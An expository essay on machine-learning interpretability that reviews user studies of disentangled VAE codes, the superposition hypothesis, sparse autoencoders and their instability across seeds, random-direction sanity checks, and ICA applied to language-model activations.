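Disentanglement scores compare a code with a list of factors, but they do not measure whether a person can use the code. Ross, Chen and colleagues tested this directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021). Each participant saw a starting image and a target, both from the same model, with a slider for each latent dimension. Participants tried to make the starting image match the target by moving the sliders, which changed the image immediately. Someone who knows which slider controls width can set it directly, rather than trying sliders at random or watching the match percentage on the screen and keeping whatever raises it.

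Ross and colleagues first tried the task on dSprites and on artificial curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. They recruited 15 people per data set on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person attempted five puzzles with each of three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a plain VAE, and a generator whose sliders were the true factors.

| Model | dSprites: DCI | dSprites: puzzles solved | Curves: DCI | Curves: puzzles solved |
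|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |
| VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

People did better with the more disentangled models, but even with the true factors they failed to solve a quarter of the dSprites puzzles. In a smaller think-aloud study, one participant found it confusing that two of the dSprites VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally, which is an effect of the rotated code described earlier.

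An easier-looking test did not distinguish the models. Participants saw latent traversals, or sets of example images, and guessed whether one hidden dimension had a low, medium or high value. With example images of the curves, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. They could match pictures by eye without working out what the dimension meant, so reading traversals correctly is poor evidence that people understand the model.

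The test of a TC penalty used models trained on MNIST, each with five continuous latent dimensions. Fifteen people per model worked on seven puzzles each. One model was a β-TCVAE with an additional discrete latent variable, which was trained with labels to encode the digit's identity.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Difficulty rating (1–7) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | 15.5 |
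| VAE | 40% | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | none (no encoder) |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 | 20.8 |

The β-TCVAE's lead of 22 percentage points over the VAE is about 2.1 standard errors. Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests, so they set a significance threshold of 0.00011, and the lead is far from meeting it. They also used only one trained model per condition, although VAEs vary a good deal with the random seed. The β-TCVAE had the highest reconstruction error, so it can probably draw a narrower range of digits than the others, which makes it easier to hit a target by luck. Ross and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt it explains much, because the model with digit labels had a lower error and still did better.

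The MNIST results exclude participants who solved none of the seven puzzles, which makes the hard models look easier than they were. In the hardest condition, an autoencoder with ten dimensions, only 42% of participants remained.

In a separate think-aloud study with ten students, eight found the β-TCVAE easier to understand than the autoencoder, and nine found it harder than the version with digit labels. The students often disagreed about what to call its dimensions, and their suggestions for one included "thickness", "closedness" and "0-1". But in the labelled model, most students described one dimension as some kind of rotation or skew.

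Ross and colleagues conclude that methods which improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models of real data easier to interpret. I think this is plausible for the TC penalty but not established.

A label giving the digit's identity lowered participants' difficulty rating by 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 points for switching from a VAE to a β-TCVAE.

Later user studies tested methods other than TC penalties, so the 2021 experiment remains the most direct evidence. In *GANravel* (2023), participants used an editing tool to separate directions in a GAN themselves, such as age from gender, and rated how well it worked. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) describes three studies with 21 to 23 people each. In one, participants saw an image with two lists of five concepts and said which list they preferred. A preference is weaker evidence than a solved puzzle, because people can prefer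 an explanation they could not use.

### What a readable code leaves unexplained

A code can be useful for checking data even if it is only partly disentangled. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) uses a β-VAE to look for shortcuts, which are properties that predict the label in a data set but have nothing to do with the task. The method finds latent dimensions that correlate with the label, and a person then inspects their traversals. In one example from lung images, a single dimension changed both the position and the appearance of the lungs, but the person could still see the change in position.

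This finding describes the data, so it shows that a classifier could use position, but not that any particular classifier does. Suppose all the diseased lungs in the training set, and none of the healthy ones, lie left of centre. A classifier that examines the tissue and one that checks only the position would give the same answers on these images, and the VAE's code would be the same whichever classifier was used. To tell the classifiers apart, one would have to test them on a healthy lung left of centre or examine their internal workings.

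A classifier still needs explaining even if its only input is the readable code. We can learn what information it receives from the names of the dimensions, but not how it combines that information. For example, it might predict disease when exactly one of position and size is above average. If the two vary independently and each is above average half the time, neither alone is related to the prediction. Decoders need explaining for the same reason, as Liang and colleagues showed with their spot-drawing network.

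### Why the penalty does not carry over to language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated concepts.

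The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and an activation is a sum of the directions of the features present:

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any given token. The number of features, $m$, is much larger than the number of dimensions.

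With superposition, a model could represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values leaves the right answer. If two are present, each measures 0.5, which is weaker but still detectable. If all three are present, they cancel and the activation is zero. Superposition therefore works only when few features occur together.

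If the hypothesis is right, a TC penalty is poorly suited to these networks. The penalty shapes a small code while a model is learning it, but these networks are already trained, and training them further with the penalty would change what we want to explain. We could instead train a separate VAE on the activations, but a small code would have too few dimensions to give each feature its own, just as two axes are too few for the three features.

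An ordinary encoder without added noise cannot produce a large code of 73,728 independent entries from 2,304 numbers. If the entries were independent, more than 2,304 of them would sometimes be active at once, and some of those would then determine the rest.

Useful features also tend to occur together. Suppose that among 1,000 passages, 50 are recipes, 60 contain a measured quantity such as "200 grams", and 40 are recipes that contain one. If the features were independent, we would expect only 3 passages to have both. Their TC is 0.10 nats, about half the entropy of the recipe feature. Both features are useful, because laboratory instructions contain quantities without being recipes, and some recipes omit quantities. As with height and foot length, a TC penalty would discourage a model from giving each feature its own entry.

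### Sparsity instead of independence

The usual tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which works as follows:

1. Choose a layer of a trained model, run a large amount of text through the model, and collect the activations. The model itself stays frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) notes in its description of the method.
2. Encode each activation as a much longer code, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
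3. Rebuild the activation as $\hat x = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one learned feature.
4. Train the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$. The second term adds up the sizes of the entries, which pushes most of them to zero. TopK versions drop this term and keep only the $k$ largest entries.
5. Interpret an entry by reading the texts that activate it most, or change it and see how the model's output changes.

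| | VAE with a TC penalty | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What it encodes | Images or other data | Activations of a trained network |
| Typical code | 10 numbers for 4,096 pixels | 73,728 entries for 2,304 numbers |
| Assumption | Factors vary independently | Few features are present at once |
| Use after training | Describing or generating data | Labelling and editing activations |

The average sparsity penalty depends only on the average size of each entry, so recipes and quantities can co-occur without any extra penalty. But sparsity can still mix dependent features. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 whenever they are present. With one entry for each feature, the entry sizes add up to an average of 0.11 per passage. If the SAE uses a third entry for passages with both features, pointing halfway between the two directions, the average falls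 to 0.087 with the same reconstruction. The three-entry code therefore has a lower penalty, but it has no single entry that means "recipe".

Researchers have observed a related fault called feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of an entry for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because a more specific entry already covers that word.

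### Different seeds, different features

SAEs are also sensitive to the random seed, as VAEs are. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner by both encoder and decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. That threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but a chance match is very unlikely because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

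For Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

Many of the features found in only one run were easy to describe. For example, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other run responded to fragments inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses some features of the model that a person would recognise.

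*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in other models. When trained on text from the Pile, a large public collection, two sparse autoencoders with different random seeds shared 54% of their features for GPT-2 and 58% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 11% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Larger models may need more training data before different seeds produce similar features, and this study used only 100 to 150 million tokens.

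The amount of training data does affect which features an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. Only 2% of features closely matched the reference when the SAE was trained on 5 million activations, and 29% did with 50 million. But reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data, so it is weak evidence of whether the features would appear again.

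They also proved that two such SAEs should learn the same features if they have the same objective and the same kind of data, training approaches the best possible solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the features. The theorem assumes this last condition, called identifiability, and does not show that SAEs meet it. Without it, more data may not bring the features into agreement.

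Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others in which the features that differed between runs contributed little to reconstruction and fell into small groups of directions, and these groups did recur between runs. This would mean that different runs find the same subspace but different axes within it, much as a VAE without a diagonal posterior can settle on any rotation of its code.

### Do SAEs beat random directions?

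In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find real features. They began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct feature count and sparsity.

When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the other three found almost none. The features were active independently of one another, so co-occurrence cannot explain the failures. TopK did best here, although Paulo and Belrose had found it less stable across seeds than SAEs with the ordinary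 sparsity penalty.

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change, though the threshold for activating each feature can.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

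Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained on Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens and compared on four measures, one of which was reconstruction. The fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen version, 60% for the version with a frozen encoder and 58% for the version with a frozen decoder.

The second measure was whether a language model could describe a feature well enough for another copy of the model to predict which passages activate it. Accuracy was 0.90 for the full SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.70.

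The third test, sparse probing, picks the one feature that best indicates a known concept, such as the topic of a news story, and uses it to classify new texts. In one comparison, the full SAE and the frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

The last measure was causal editing, which tests, for instance, whether changing some features changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken there. The full SAE scored 0.72–0.74 at most sparsity levels, the frozen encoder 0.63 and the frozen decoder 0.57–0.62. The soft-frozen version's best score was 0.78.

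Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is mainly true of the soft-frozen baseline, whose directions are far from random. Training can change each direction until it is 0.8 times its starting vector plus 0.6 times a learned perpendicular vector. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature, so a learned part of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for real learning. The fully frozen baselines did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The case against current measures is therefore strongest for sparse probing, where random directions did as well as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against the method.

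### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs had already done poorly in practical comparisons. In one evaluation of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. In another, asking a model to mention a concept steered its output better than changing an SAE feature did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority.

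Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position* (2026, first released in 2025) that these tasks all begin with a concept someone has already chosen. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the goal is to find the concept. For example, a researcher might ask which concepts predict that people will click on a headline, or which ones a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. Prompting and ordinary classifiers are less suited to such questions because they need a concept to start from.

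The argument is convincing for the headlines. If researchers use an SAE to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, they can test it on new headlines without the SAE, so it does not matter whether another seed would have led to a different hypothesis. But that hypothesis is about the data, as is the search for shortcuts in lung images, whereas the poem question is about the network. The network may not use a feature even if its description is appealing. Changing the feature and observing the output is a better test, provided that changing a random direction does not have the same effect.

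### Independence methods on activations

Researchers have also applied independence measures directly to trained language models. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests which SAE features carry information about whether a film review is positive that the other features don't already provide. For each of the 512 most active features in a very small model, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label. A feature passes if a classifier relies on it sufficiently more than on its copy.

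Of the 512 features, 129 passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far because a real feature for recipes should fail a test about film reviews. The error guarantee also assumes that the features are Gaussian, which is a poor fit for values that are often exactly zero.

*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) comes closest to minimising TC on a trained network, by applying linear independent component analysis (ICA) to the activations. After the usual rescaling, the rotation with the lowest TC is the one that minimises the sum of the components' entropies. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so ICA looks for the directions in which the activations are least Gaussian.

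The standard algorithm often failed on language models, partly because a few activations are extremely large. Liu and Han scaled every activation to the same length and accepted a result once 95% of its components had converged. With a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, these changes raised the number of usable layers from 2 to 10 of the model's 12. The method does not require training another network.

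They then drew 150 components at random from three language models. Experts could label 142, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert wrote new sentences to test those 127 labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. One component in GPT-2 responded to "after" in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball, but hardly at all when "through" replaced it. Another stayed near zero in a sentence about a library but was active on "bank", "deposit", "withdraw" and "cash", so it seems to respond to a financial context rather than a single word.

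The audit covered only ICA components, so it does not show how many random directions the same experts could have labelled. The benchmark results help fill this gap. ICA was competitive with public SAEs on sparse probing and better than principal components. Because it has far fewer components than an SAE has features, its score is less likely to come from chance matches. ICA was also better than the SAEs at removing one class of information without disturbing others when the edits involved a small or moderate number of components.

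ICA is still limited by its assumption of independence. In the earlier example, recipes and quantities have a correlation of about 0.71, but ICA forces its components to be uncorrelated, so no two components can match both features. ICA also cannot return more components than the activation has dimensions, so it can return at most 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. If the superposition hypothesis is right, most of the model's features will have no component of their own. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a quick first look that can help researchers decide where a larger SAE is worth training.
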